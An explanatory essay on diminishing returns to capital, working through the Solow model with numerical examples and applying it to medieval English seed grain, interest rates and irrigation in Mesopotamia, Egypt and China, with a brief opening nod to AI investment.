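# Diminishing returns to capital and the limits of growth by investment, from seed grain to AI

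## Why adding capital alone stops raising income

Living standards depend on output per head, which hardly rose for most of history. In *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2024) estimates that the average person before 1800 had an income of two or three dollars a day in present-day prices. She cites an estimate that income per head in England grew by about 0.2% a year between 1272 and 1800, a rate that doubles it every 350 years. In the United States it has since grown at a little under 2% a year, which doubles it in one long generation. Many accounts attribute the change solely to people saving and investing more.

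In economics, capital means produced goods that people use to make other goods, such as seed, canals, roads, machines, buildings and computer chips. The saving rate is the share of output that a society sets aside for investment, and capital deepening is a rise in capital per worker. The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. On a farm with ten workers, the first plough adds a great deal of output, the fifth adds less, and the fifteenth sits unused. This fall in the marginal product, when capital grows but labour, land and technique do not, is called diminishing returns to capital. It is the main reason to doubt that investment alone can make a country rich.

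Artificial intelligence has revived this old question. Companies are investing heavily in the chips and buildings needed to run AI, and some economists ask whether this could bring explosive growth, which they often define as world output growing more than 30% a year.

### The investment-centred view

Adam Smith gave the view its classic form in 1776 in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*. He distinguished workers who produce something that can be sold later, such as craftsmen, from workers who do not, such as household servants. A rich man who spends his revenue on servants has nothing to show for it at the end of the year. If he saves it, he or whoever borrows it from him can employ people who reproduce the value of what they consume plus a profit, and next year's output is larger. "Capitals are increased by parsimony," Smith wrote, and he held that thrift,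 more than hard work, is the immediate cause of the increase. But in the same chapter he noted that interest had fallen from ten per cent or more in feudal times to four, three or even two per cent in the most improved parts of the Europe of his day. He attributed this to rich countries having so much more capital that each unit of it earned less.

Karl Marx agreed that accumulation drives capitalism. But accumulation needs profits, profits need capitalist production, and capitalist production needs capital and hired workers already in place, so something earlier must have started the process. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx ridiculed the moral tale that a frugal elite saved while lazy rascals squandered, and pointed instead to conquest, enslavement and robbery. He defined this "primitive" or original accumulation more narrowly than the phrase suggests, as the process that separated producers,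 above all peasants, from their land and tools and left them with only their labour to sell.

A cruder version treats original accumulation as a hoard of plunder that later paid for factories. McCloskey (2009) argues in *Saving, Investment, Greed, and Original Accumulation Do Not Explain Growth* that nobody can store up saving from an age of piracy for an age of industry, because capital wears out. Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. At 5% a year, 1,000 units of capital from 1600 would shrink to about a tenth of a unit by 1780, which supports her argument. But land and landless workers do not wear out like that, so her argument does not refute Marx's own definition.

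In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), the development economist W. Arthur Lewis wrote that the central problem of his subject was how a community that saves and invests 4 or 5% of its national income comes to save 12 to 15%. He attributed the change mainly to growing profits rather than greater thrift. In a poor and crowded country, many people working on family plots, at the docks and in market stalls add next to nothing to output. Capitalists can hire them at a wage somewhat above subsistence for as long as this surplus of workers lasts. The capitalists reinvest their profits and hire more people, which raises profits further. Since most saving comes from profits, the national saving rate rises. Returns need not fall while the surplus lasts, because each new machine comes with a new worker.

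Lewis was clear that this ends when capital has caught up with the supply of labour, because wages then rise and reduce profits. Higher food prices can have the same effect sooner. He also counted knowledge and skills as part of capital and treated the growth of capital and of technique as a single phenomenon. That is convenient for his model but makes his claim about capital hard to test, since any improvement in technique counts in its favour.

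The economic historian W. W. Rostow (1960), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, supplied the metaphor of the take-off, a decade or two in which investment may rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more, and after which growth is normal. He dated Britain's to the two decades after 1783. Economists now use "takeoff" for any lasting rise in the growth rate of output per head. But Rostow too thought that the immediate stimulus in Britain was mainly technological, and he attributed the ceiling on output per head in earlier societies to their lack of modern science.

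Development planners held the purest version of the idea that capital alone is enough to raise income. They borrowed a model from the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar and used it with less care than its makers, as Boianovsky and Hoover (2009) point out in *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics*. Suppose that four units of capital always yield one unit of output a year and, for simplicity, that nothing wears out. A country that saves 20% of its output then adds 5% to its capital each year, so its output also grows by 5%. If it saves 40%, its output grows by 10% a year forever.

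### McCloskey's objection

McCloskey attacks all of this on economic and historical grounds. Her economic argument is that more capital without new ideas for using it brings "rapidly diminishing returns". Her main example is the Dutch project, begun after 1927, to dam and drain the Zuider Zee, an inlet of the North Sea, for farmland. By the late twentieth century it had come nowhere near to justifying its cost. The example fits her argument less well than she suggests, because the return disappointed mainly because, as she says herself, the Netherlands had stopped being a chiefly agricultural country. That changed what the land was worth, which is different from putting too much capital into the same land. She also cites John Maynard Keynes, who thought in 1936 that a well-run modern community could drive the return on new capital down to about zero within a generation.

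The historical ground is that heavy investment is ancient. Medieval European peasants kept back upwards of a quarter of their grain for seed, Asian rice growers put enormous sums into terraces and irrigated fields, China had its Grand Canal and Rome its Appian Way, and none of them had a modern rise in income. To explain modern growth by something so common, McCloskey writes, is like explaining a barn fire by the oxygen in the air. Oxygen is necessary, but it was there the day before as well. (Her own candidate for the spark is liberalism, the idea that ordinary people need no one's permission to try out a venture. The case against capital does not depend on it.)

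Lewis and Rostow claimed that investment's share of income rose from around 5% to 10 or 15%. Ancient canals do not refute this, because they show only that investment is old. Population growth also complicates the argument from antiquity. In Malthusian adjustment, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, higher income raises population until income per head falls back. An irrigation canal that feeds twice as many people at the old standard of living has been a very productive investment, but it has not raised income per head. The fact that ancient investors stayed poor therefore cannot show whether returns to capital had fallen or population had caught up. A figure for how much a higher saving rate can raise income per head would settle the dispute with Lewis and Rostow.

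### The Solow model

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a model that explains why adding capital alone stops raising income. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) rejects the Harrod–Domar assumption that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, but keeps the other Harrod–Domar assumptions. Firms in the model can substitute capital and labour for each other. The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or invest.

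Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = F(K, L)

Solow assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling capital and labour together doubles output. In his main case, capital on its own has diminishing returns. He also assumed that people save a constant share s of output, that all saving becomes investment, and that everyone who wants work has it.

In Solow's article Y is net output, what remains after the economy has made good its worn-out capital, so capital simply grows by sY each year. It is more useful to bring the wear into the open. Let Y be gross output, from which nobody has yet set anything aside for replacement, and let δ be the rate of depreciation. Gross investment is sY, wear and obsolescence take away δK, and the difference is net investment:

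change in K = sY − δK

Now let the workforce grow at a rate n. Income per head depends on capital per worker, k = K/L, and k grows at the rate at which capital grows minus the rate at which the workforce grows. Dividing the last equation by K gives the growth rate of capital, so

growth rate of k = sY/K − δ − n

Multiply both sides by k, and write y for output per worker, Y/L:

change in k = s·y − (n + δ)·k

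When δ is zero, this is Solow's original equation. Here s·y is saving per worker, and (n + δ)·k is the investment per worker needed to keep k constant by replacing worn-out capital and equipping new workers.

As capital per worker, k, rises, the investment needed to keep it constant rises in proportion, since twice as many machines need twice as many repairs. Saving per worker is a fixed share of output per worker, which rises less than in proportion to k because of diminishing returns. Saving therefore exceeds the investment needed when capital is scarce, but the gap closes as capital accumulates. When the two are equal, investment only replaces worn-out capital and equips new workers, so capital per worker stops rising. Economists call this point the steady state. It is stable because capital per worker rises toward it in an economy that starts below it and falls toward it in one that starts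 above it.

### One saving rate, then another

Solow worked through several forms of F, of which the Cobb–Douglas function is the most common. A standard version is Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), which makes output per worker y = k^(1/3). The exponent of one third means that 1% more capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of 1%. In a competitive economy, the exponent is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

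Let population be constant, so that n is zero, and let 5% of capital wear out each year. In the steady state saving equals depreciation:

s·k^(1/3) = 0.05·k, and therefore k^(2/3) = s/0.05

At a saving rate of 20% the right-hand side is 4, which gives k = 8 and y = 2. As a check, 20% of 2 and 5% of 8 are both 0.4. Doubling the saving rate to 40% raises the right-hand side to 8, and capital per worker settles at about 22.6 and output per worker at 2.83. Income rises by 41% and then stops growing, even though the society continues to save twice as large a share of its output.

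The same formula gives the result for any saving rate:

| Saving rate | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Consumption per worker | Marginal product of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.083 |
| 40% | 22.6 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 0.042 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| 100% | 89.4 | 4.47 | 0 | 0.017 |

Raising the saving rate from 20% to 40% raises output by 41% but consumption by only 6%, because most of the extra output goes into maintaining the extra capital. Consumption peaks at 1.72, when the saving rate is one third. Above that rate, the added capital takes more output to maintain than it produces. At 40%, for example, the last unit of capital yields 0.042 a year, while 0.05 of it wears out.

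In this model, a higher saving rate permanently raises the level of income but only temporarily raises its growth rate. When saving jumps from 20% to 40%, growth in output per worker jumps from zero to about 1.7% a year. It averages 1.25% over the first ten years, about 0.7% over the next ten, and less than 0.1% between the fiftieth year and the hundredth. This is a level effect, a one-time gain in income that arrives slowly, so it is easily mistaken for a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Solow's article implies that saving has no growth effect but does not stress the point. According to Boianovsky and Hoover, the Australian economist Trevor Swan, who published much the same model in 1956, was the first to show that higher saving raises growth only for a time.

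The model also fits Keynes's remark about the return on capital fairly well. If an economy in the steady state for a 20% saving rate starts saving 40%, then after 33 years a new unit of capital earns only enough to cover its own depreciation.

### A sixteen-fold rise

In the steady state, output per worker is proportional to the square root of the saving rate, including in Solow's own version with a growing workforce. Rostow's doubling of the investment rate would therefore raise steady-state output per worker by 41%, and Lewis's tripling, from 5 to 15%, would raise it by 73%. These gains are substantial but much smaller than modern growth, which McCloskey puts at a factor of at least sixteen in *Why Economics Can't Explain the Modern World* and about thirty in her later work.

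To raise output per worker 16-fold through capital alone, capital per worker has to increase 4,096-fold (16 cubed) and the saving rate 256-fold (16 squared). A society that began by saving 5% of its output would have to save almost thirteen times its entire output. Only a society that began by saving less than 0.4% could do it, and one that began just below that limit would end up consuming almost nothing. A thirtyfold rise in output per worker would require a 27,000-fold increase in capital per worker and a 900-fold increase in the saving rate.

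What can produce such a rise in the model is better technique. Solow allowed for it by multiplying the production function by a factor A that grows over time:

Y = A·K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

This A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of capital and labour. Growth accounting, a method Solow set out in 1957, measures TFP growth as the part of output growth that added inputs do not account for. TFP covers new machines and seeds, better organisation, and anything else that gets more out of the same inputs, so it is a name for a quantity more than an explanation of it.

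With the saving rate unchanged, a sixteen-fold rise in output per worker needs A to rise 6.3 times, which over two centuries is a little over 0.9% a year. Capital per worker then rises sixteen-fold as well, without anybody becoming thriftier, because people save the same share of a larger output. If A grows by 1% a year, output and capital per worker both end up growing by 1.5%. (Solow's article prints a lower rate for output than for capital. This is a slip in the algebra, since capital that comes from a constant share of output cannot outgrow output for ever.)

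Rich countries have vastly more capital per worker than poor ones, but that would be true whether saving raised their incomes, as Smith and Rostow argued, or technique improved first and investment followed. McCloskey thinks technique came first, with innovation continually raising the marginal product of capital and so drawing in investment. The return on capital is better evidence for telling the two accounts apart. If saving drives growth, the return should fall steeply as capital accumulates. In the example, it falls by three quarters between a 5% and a 20% saving rate. Improvements in technique can keep the return from falling.

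### What the result rests on

The arithmetic depends mainly on two assumptions, that technique stays fixed and that capital can replace labour only in part.

The exponent of one third suits machines and buildings, but people also invest in schooling and in organisation. The Independent Institute's *All Monocausal Theories of Economic Growth Are Wrong*, a reply to McCloskey, argues that as any one form of capital runs into rapidly diminishing returns, the other forms become scarcer by comparison and more worth investing in. On this view, growth comes from accumulating many kinds of capital together.

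Counting skill and education as capital can greatly weaken diminishing returns. Suppose that this human capital has an exponent of one third of its own and also depreciates at 5%. Output per worker in the steady state is then proportional to the product of the saving rates for physical and human capital. If both rates rise fourfold, say from 5 to 20%, output rises sixteen-fold. Such a large rise in income through investment is then possible, though still difficult. If the exponents on all forms of capital added up to one, returns to capital as a whole would not diminish, and a higher saving rate would raise growth permanently. Boianovsky and Hoover record that the new growth theory of the 1980s began with this assumption, and that Solow was critical of it.

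So the algebra rules out a sixteen-fold rise in income from machines and buildings, but not from capital in the widest sense, which includes education. The argument against that has to rest on history. McCloskey points out that elementary schooling in early nineteenth-century England was poor by the standards of Sweden or Prussia, which industrialised later, and that a university degree raises earnings by at most 50% over a secondary education. The English comparison is the stronger evidence, because if growth had depended on schooling, it should have started elsewhere.

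The other assumption concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If firms raise capital per worker by 1% when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, the elasticity is 1, which is the Cobb–Douglas case. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1, where returns diminish faster than in the example. The extreme is the Harrod–Domar case of fixed proportions, in which one more machine adds nothing once every worker has a machine. Output then depends on a weak link, a task that production needs and that abundant capital cannot replace. Solow found an exception in which growth never stops, provided that capital replaces labour easily enough and the saving rate is high enough.

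Solow also left out land, assuming that production uses no scarce resource that people cannot add to. He remarked that scarce land would make the model "more Ricardian", after David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who worried that a growing population would strain a limited supply of land. Swan included land and let population respond to income. If technology does not improve, output per head in his model falls until population and capital both stop growing. This gloomier model suits a world of grain fields and irrigation canals better than Solow's does.

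### How investment can drive decades of fast growth

Investment still matters, and growth from it can be fast. Solow noted that when an economy has less capital than its steady state requires, capital and output grow faster than the workforce until it reaches that state. An economy that starts far from its steady state grows this way for a long time.

If the government or capitalists of the economy in the first row of the table push its saving rate from 5% to 40%, output per worker rises from 1 to 1.73 after ten years, 2.10 after twenty, 2.33 after thirty and 2.48 after forty, on the way to 2.83. Income per head more than doubles within a generation without any improvement in technique. But annual growth slows from 5.6% in the first decade to 2.0% in the second, 1.0% in the third and 0.6% in the fourth.

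Real countries can prolong growth from investment. While Lewis's surplus workers are still moving from family plots into factories, new capital has new workers to use it, so its return holds up. A poor country can also copy techniques from richer ones, which raises A at the same time as K. Both make it hard to tell during a boom how much of the growth will last. The return on new capital is a better guide than the growth rate, because an economy ten years into a pure investment drive can grow at a similar rate to one with a lasting source of growth. In the example, the return falls from 0.33 to 0.11 after ten years, when output is still growing at about 2.8% a year.

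## Seed grain in medieval England

Seed is the simplest case of McCloskey's argument that heavy investment is ancient, and medieval records are good enough to check it. A farmer has to save part of each harvest to sow for the next. That share depends on the yield-to-seed ratio, the number of bushels harvested for each bushel sown. At a ratio of 4, a farmer must sow a quarter of the harvest just to produce the same harvest again, compared with only 5% at a ratio of 20. Heavy saving of seed is therefore a sign of poor yields more than of thrift.

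### What the accounts contain

The evidence comes from manors, the estates of lords, bishops and monasteries. The owner usually kept a home farm, the demesne, run by a reeve or bailiff. Each year at Michaelmas (29 September), after the harvest, this manager had to account to the owner's auditor for the grain he had sown, threshed and sold. Dividing the threshed grain by the seed that produced it gives the yield ratio. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Yield-Raising Strategies in Medieval England* (Schneider 2011) uses such accounts for 49 manors of the Bishop of Winchester between 1349 and 1370. Schneider considers them fairly reliable because the auditors were looking for fraud. But they cover only lords' farms, and most people lived on peasant holdings that left no accounts.

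McCloskey and Nash (1984), in *Corn at Interest*, put the ratio of harvest to seed at about 4, which made seed a quarter of the crop. (This is not John Nash the game theorist.) They also counted the work peasants put into ploughing fallow fields and cleaning ditches, which benefited only much later harvests. They concluded from this, and from food making up most of income, that "medieval people saved a lot."

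### The return on one more bushel

Medieval English farmers harvested four bushels for every bushel they sowed, an average return of 300% a year on seed. Whether it was worth sowing more depended on the marginal return, the extra harvest from one extra bushel of seed. On a fixed area of land, this was much lower than the average because more plants shared the same soil, water and light. This helps explain why people stayed poor despite the high average return.

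Suppose that the harvest is proportional to the cube root of the seed. The exponent of one third is an assumption for illustration, the same one as in the earlier example with machines, and not a medieval measurement. If the usual sowing is one unit and yields four,

harvest = 4 × seed^(1/3)

The marginal return is then always a third of the average return. At the usual sowing, one more bushel of seed adds 1⅓ bushels to the harvest. One of these replaces the bushel sown, leaving a gain of a third of a bushel.

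Now let the farmer sow a fixed share of every harvest and wait until the harvest settles. It settles at 8 times the square root of that share:

| Share of harvest sown | Harvest | Seed | Left to eat | Yield-to-seed ratio | Return on one more bushel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 4.62 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.67 |

Doubling the share of the harvest kept for seed from a quarter to a half raises the harvest by 41% but cuts what people eat by about 6%. Even the best possible share, one third, gives them less than 3% more food than a quarter does. This is the Solow model with capital that wears out completely every year, so the harvest adjusts quickly. It rises by 26% in the first year and by a total of 40% after three, then almost stops growing.

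Schneider's data allow a rough test of the assumption. He compared each manor with itself over time, allowing for weather, prices and the area sown. In years when a reeve sowed more wheat per acre than usual, he harvested almost no more per acre. When different manors are compared, those that sowed an extra bushel per acre harvested about 2.2 bushels more, most likely because managers sowed more thickly where the land or the farming was better. The comparison over time is closer to the choice a farmer faced, and it puts the return on extra wheat seed even below 1.33. But the estimate is imprecise, because reeves seldom changed how thickly they sowed.

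A reeve could also use more seed by sowing more land. But when he sowed 10% more acres of wheat than his manor's average, each acre yielded about a third of a bushel less. Schneider suggests the extra sowing may have disturbed the crop rotation, spread scarce workers too thinly or pushed wheat onto poorer soil.

### What grain prices reveal about interest

If capital had been abundant in medieval England, lenders would have earned low returns, but loans are poor evidence of what they earned. According to *The ‘Buying and Selling of Money for Time’*, a study of medieval exchange and interest rates, the Church's ban on usury may have encouraged lenders to disguise their charges. Bell, Brooks and Moore (2009) add in *Interest in Medieval accounts* that historians have used so many different terms and methods that their figures are hard to compare.

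McCloskey and Nash got round this by using the price of wheat. Stored grain is an investment that earns its owner nothing until he sells it. The price therefore has to rise enough between one harvest and the next to pay for the barn, the grain that rots and the interest on the money tied up. If it rose by less, owners would sell sooner, which would lower the autumn price and raise the spring price until storage paid again. So the average rise in price within a harvest year measures the cost of storage.

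They took their prices from a nineteenth-century collection by the historian J. E. Thorold Rogers and found 1,075 pairs of prices from the same village and harvest year, between 1260 and 1400. In the 22 pairs that run from May to July, for example, the price rose by an average of 5.5%, or 2.7% a month. Over all pairs of months, the rise was 2 to 3% a month, or 27 to 43% a year. They thought the true annual rate was closer to 30% than to 40%.

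This figure of about 30% includes the costs of rotting and barns as well as interest, so the interest rate was lower. McCloskey and Nash thought that rotting cost at most about 10% a year and barns very little, and they settled on an interest rate of something over 20%. Their figures for livestock were higher. At Crawley in Hampshire in the early thirteenth century, a flock of sheep worth about £56 earned about £25 a year, or 45%, before the cost of its upkeep. Hire charges for milk cows implied about 35%, before the cost of feed.

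Their grain figures may be too high. The data contain more pairs of dates a month or two apart than chance would produce, perhaps because owners sold more often when prices were climbing quickly. Pairs more than two months apart give only 23% a year. Subtracting up to 10% for rotting leaves 13% or more.

In *The Cost of Capital and Medieval Agricultural Technique* (1988), the economic historian Gregory Clark estimated the return on safer assets. He used land rents and the price of rent charges, which gave the buyer a fixed yearly payment from a piece of land. He found that the return before 1350 was at least two and a half times its level after 1750, so if a safe investment paid 4% in the later period, it paid at least 10% in the earlier one. Part of the difference between his estimate and McCloskey and Nash's is probably due to different borrowers. McCloskey and Nash note that commercial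 loans among the rich carried fairly modern rates, while rates far above 50 or 100% were common on personal loans.

### Scarce capital and small gains

All these estimates suggest that capital was scarce, which seems to contradict the idea that medieval farmers had run into diminishing returns. McCloskey and Nash asked why Europeans were so poor if interest rates were so high. A family that invested a tenth of its income every year at 20% would own almost nineteen years' income after two decades. Some families rose quickly this way, but society as a whole did not. One explanation they suggest is that good investment opportunities ran out after the first few.

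A farmer who can earn interest elsewhere will sow more only as long as an extra bushel returns the bushel plus the interest. At an interest rate of 33%, he stops when seed takes a quarter of the harvest, the share medieval farmers sowed. If the rate fell to 5%, he would sow 32% of the harvest. His harvest would rise by 13%, but after setting aside the extra seed he would eat only 2.6% more. The return on the next bushel can be high while the total gain from further investment is small, because the return falls quickly and the seed is gone after one season.

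Hunger and risk explain why people did not save enough seed to push the return lower. McCloskey and Nash put famines at one every 10 or 15 years, and harvests at an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 35. If the return on extra seed varies in proportion to the harvest, a bushel that brings in 1.33 bushels on average brings in less than one in about one year out of four, when the family most needs food. A family that went from saving a quarter of its harvest for seed to saving half would also have to eat a third less in the first year.

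Borrowing helped little. In an example from McCloskey and Nash, a man borrows ten shillings in February to buy eight bushels of rye and repays in August at 2% interest a month. By then the new harvest has lowered the price of rye by 30%, so he has to sell almost 13 bushels to clear the debt. The price of barley or oats bought on credit for spring sowing would have fallen as much, and seed that returned 1.33 could not have repaid the loan.

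The same fear of hunger did not lead people to store much grain, because storage was expensive. At Crawley, usable accounts from 170 years between 1208 and 1448 record wheat from an earlier harvest only nine times, and that wheat amounts to less than 2% of the wheat grown. People saved a quarter of the crop as seed, which gave an immediate return, but kept almost nothing in reserve. This is hard to reconcile with a general abundance of saving.

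High interest rates therefore weaken McCloskey's case in one respect. Medieval people saved a great deal of grain for seed and were still short of capital, so their high saving rate does not show that further saving was useless. More barns, animals, drains and better soil might have paid well, since they last longer than a season. But the timing of the later fall in interest rates gives some support to her main point, that saving was too common in history to have started modern growth. Rates had fallen steeply by the seventeenth century. Between 1618 and 1644, the price of wheat in the Oxford market rose between harvests at only about 11% a year, and in late seventeenth-century Lincolnshire almost anyone with spare cash lent it at 4½ to 6%. McCloskey and Nash called this fall an early stirring of modern growth, but capital had been cheap for a century or more before sustained growth in income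 per head began.

### Is seed really investment?

In accounting terms, seed adds nothing to a country's capital, because the bushel a farmer sows this autumn replaces the one he sowed last autumn. Gross saving is a quarter of the harvest, but net saving, after replacement, is close to zero. Historians of national income therefore leave seed out of output. Measured this way, a farmer who harvests four bushels and sows one has an income of three, eats all three and saves nothing.

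Lewis and Rostow's starting figure of about 5% is a share of national income, which excludes seed, so it is not comparable with the quarter of the harvest that medieval farmers kept for seed. By their measure, medieval England may well have saved very little.

McCloskey's reply, that much modern investment is replacement too, is fair. In the steady state of the Solow model all investment is replacement, and in rich countries today most gross investment replaces worn-out capital. If replacement does not count as saving, much of what modern firms invest does not count either. The reply works best for thrift as a habit. A hungry family that sets aside a quarter of its grain every autumn is abstaining from consumption, even if an accountant would not call it saving.

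The objection is stronger when applied to growth, though. The theory that income rises because capital per worker rises is about net investment, so replacing the same amount of seed each year cannot test it. Modern firms also often improve their capital when they replace it, since they usually buy a better machine than the one they scrap, whereas a medieval farmer mostly sowed grain from his last crop. The best evidence against saving as the cause of growth is therefore the small gain from sowing more seed, rather than the large share of the harvest that people already sowed.

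### Soil nitrogen as an investment left unmade

Investing savings in the soil was more promising. Grain needs nitrogen and removes it with each harvest, while land under pasture slowly recovers it. The historian Michael Postan argued that medieval yields were low because villages had too little pasture to keep their ploughland fertile. Clark (1992), in *The Economics of Exhaustion, the Postan Thesis, and the Agricultural Revolution*, objects that this implies early cultivators were ignorant, irrational or bound by custom. He argues that they knew what pasture did for the soil but were too impatient to make the large capital investment needed to build up nitrogen.

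Turning a field to pasture means giving up grain now for better harvests later. If it adds one bushel to every future year's harvest, it is worth giving up at most 25 bushels at 4% interest, 10 at 10%, and 5 at 20%. An improvement that required giving up 15 bushels would therefore have been worthwhile in the eighteenth century but not in the thirteenth, even for a farmer who fully understood it. In earlier work, Clark likewise attributes part of the low medieval yields to the interest cost of improving land.

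Peas, beans and vetches could also enrich the soil, but even more slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose hypothesis Schneider tested, argues that these crops at first take up nitrogen that grain could have used and store it in their roots in a form that plants cannot absorb. The roots decay so slowly that the full benefit takes centuries. A bushel due in a hundred years is worth a fiftieth of a bushel today at 4% interest, but less than a ten-thousandth at 10%. On the Winchester manors, wheat yielded slightly less per bushel of seed when the reeve had planted more legumes two years before. This fits the early loss Allen describes, but the accounts cover only two decades, too short a period to show the later gain.

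Clark's explanation implies that medieval England still had opportunities to invest, since patient people could have grown more grain without any new knowledge. But the gain would have been a level effect, with yields rising only until the soil held as much nitrogen as the new rotation could maintain.

### English incomes before 1700

Historians still dispute the estimates that would show whether centuries of saving raised income at all. Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and their colleagues estimate that English output per head grew by 0.20% a year from 1270 to 1801, enough to nearly triple it. Clark and McComb (2021), in *Before the Dawn*, find no lasting rise before 1800. Farm workers' real wages, on a scale where the 1830s are 100, fell from 153 in the late fifteenth century to 103 in the second half of the sixteenth.

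Historians who see early growth have to suppose that medieval people worked few days, perhaps only 100 a year around 1360, to reconcile high day wages with low incomes. Clark and McComb tested this with the wages of workers whose employers fed them. Someone who works 100 to 150 days a year has to buy food for the whole year with that pay, so a day's food should cost no more than 15 to 20% of a day's wage. Between 1350 and 1602 it cost about 41%, much the same as in 1834. They also added up the shares of farm output, net of seed, that went to landowners, the Church, owners of capital and workers. With such a short working year, the shares would have added up to only 73%.

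Their other evidence is about how people lived. Skeletons show no upward trend in height between 900 and 1850, and nitrogen in the bones points to a diet rich in meat and dairy food. Exeter in 1377 had 28 sellers of meat and fish to 13 bakers, a higher proportion than in 1850. Some of this evidence over-represents the better-off, since many of the graves were in monasteries and the houses they measured are those sturdy enough to survive. Much of it also dates from after the Black Death, the plague of 1348–49, when survivors were unusually well paid. The argument about food and wages is harder to dismiss and makes the very short working year implausible, but it covers only the years from 1350, so it provides little evidence about incomes in 1270.

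The plague raised land and capital per worker without anyone saving more. Clark (2016), in *Microbes and Markets*, found that the English economy also became surprisingly more efficient after the plague, but lost this gain when population grew again in the sixteenth century. Malthusian adjustment would produce this pattern, and Clark saw no sign that scarce labour had sped up technical progress.

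Cheaper capital could not have raised output per worker much more. In the Solow model with a capital exponent of one third, a fall in the net return from 10% to 4% goes with a 58% rise in output per worker if capital never wears out, and a 29% rise if 5% of it wears out each year. The near-tripling that Broadberry estimates would need other causes as well. If Clark and McComb are right, even this modest gain went into feeding a larger population.

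## Irrigation in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China

Seed lasts one season, but a canal can work for two thousand years if people keep repairing it, so irrigation is the better test of whether ancient saving could make people richer. It helped to produce more food. China's farm output was almost eight times as large in 1840 as in 980, yet income per head was about 30% lower. Population growth and falling returns to new canals could each have held income down, and the Chinese evidence is good enough to partly separate the two effects.

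### Waterworks and their upkeep

Around 256 BC, Li Bing, a governor in what is now Sichuan, began the Dujiangyan works on the Min River. A long bank in midstream splits the river without damming it, and a channel his workers cut through a hill leads one branch onto the Chengdu plain. During floods most of the water takes the other branch, and a low weir lets surplus water and gravel escape. The system still waters the plain, but only because people kept rebuilding it. For most of its history the banks were bamboo baskets full of stones. The bamboo rotted within a few years, and in winter workers drained the channels and dug out the gravel.

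The Grand Canal served mainly to transport tax grain to the capital and the army. In the early seventh century the Sui dynasty joined older waterways into a route from the lower Yangzi to the north, and in the late thirteenth the Yuan dynasty built a more direct one to Beijing. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) the canal carried about 4 million *shi* of tax grain a year, enough to feed roughly a million people in a country of more than 70 million. It crossed the Yellow River, which carries enormous amounts of silt, so the state spent heavily on dredging and dykes until the river changed course in 1855 and cut the canal.

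In Solow's model, such works depreciate quickly, so much of the investment in them only replaces what silt and floods destroy. In southern Mesopotamia, irrigation may also have damaged the land. River water contains a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates or crops absorb it. Without good drainage, the groundwater rises and brings more salt to the surface. In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that salt had ruined much of the region's farmland. They cited a shift from wheat to barley, which tolerates salt better, and a fall in barley yields from about 2,500 litres per hectare around 2400 BC to about 900 around 1700 BC. At the later yield, a community needed almost three times as much irrigated land for the same harvest. The Assyriologist Marvin Powell later disputed their reading of the ancient texts and argued that farmers knew how to wash salt out of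 their fields. Irrigation can make soil salty, but how much of Mesopotamia's decline this explains is uncertain.

Egypt largely avoided the problem. Farmers divided the Nile valley into basins with earth banks, let the summer flood stand in them for several weeks, and then drained it. The water left fertile silt and carried salt away, so the system lasted for thousands of years with modest upkeep. But it normally allowed only one crop a year, on land that the flood could reach, and once banks enclosed that land, more banks added little. In the nineteenth century Egypt's rulers built barrages and deep canals to irrigate all year round. Farmers could then grow two or more crops a year, but without the yearly flushing, salt built up, and the country had to invest in drains.

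### How far Chinese output rose

Dwight Perkins made the classic estimates of Chinese farming in *Agricultural Development in China* (1969), starting from 1368, when the Ming dynasty came to power after nearly two centuries of destruction. He estimated that the population grew from 65–80 million in 1393 to about 410 million in 1850, and that cultivated land grew from about 370 million *mu* in 1400 to 1,210 million in 1873 (a *mu* is a fifteenth of a hectare). Population therefore grew between five- and sixfold but land only a little over threefold, so each *mu* had to yield about 70% more to feed everyone as well as before.

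Perkins thought this had happened without a dramatic change in farming technique. In his account, the extra people made it possible by extending irrigation, growing two crops a year on the same field and using more manure. Consumption per head stayed roughly stable. But he calculated his national yields largely by assuming that people always ate about the same amount of grain, so the yields cannot confirm that they did.

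Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, had better yield data, including about 3,000 local observations for the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), compared with Perkins's 497. In their figures, average grain yields rose from 220 *jin* per *mu* in 1402 to 326 in 1850 (a *jin* is half a kilogram). This is an increase of 48%, too little to make up for the shrinking amount of land per person. Their series also goes back to the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127):

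| | Change from 980 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Population | 11.1 times as large |
| Cultivated land | 4.8 times as large |
| Grain yield per *mu* | 1.6 times as large |
| Farm output | 7.7 times as large |
| Total output (GDP) | 7.7 times as large |
| Output per head | 30% lower |

Irrigated rice is the best-known part of this expansion. Under the Northern Song, farmers adopted champa rice, a fast-ripening variety from what is now Vietnam, and average rice yields rose by 18%. Population more than tripled in the same period, so the new rice did little more than slow the damage from having less land per person. Later growth came increasingly from other crops, as farmers ploughed more dry land and planted maize, potatoes and cotton. Rice's share of cultivated land fell from about 60% in 1000 to 27% in 1850. Total farmland grew more than fourfold over those years, so the area under rice at most roughly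 doubled. This suggests that good sites for paddy fields were running out, although the early crop shares are rough.

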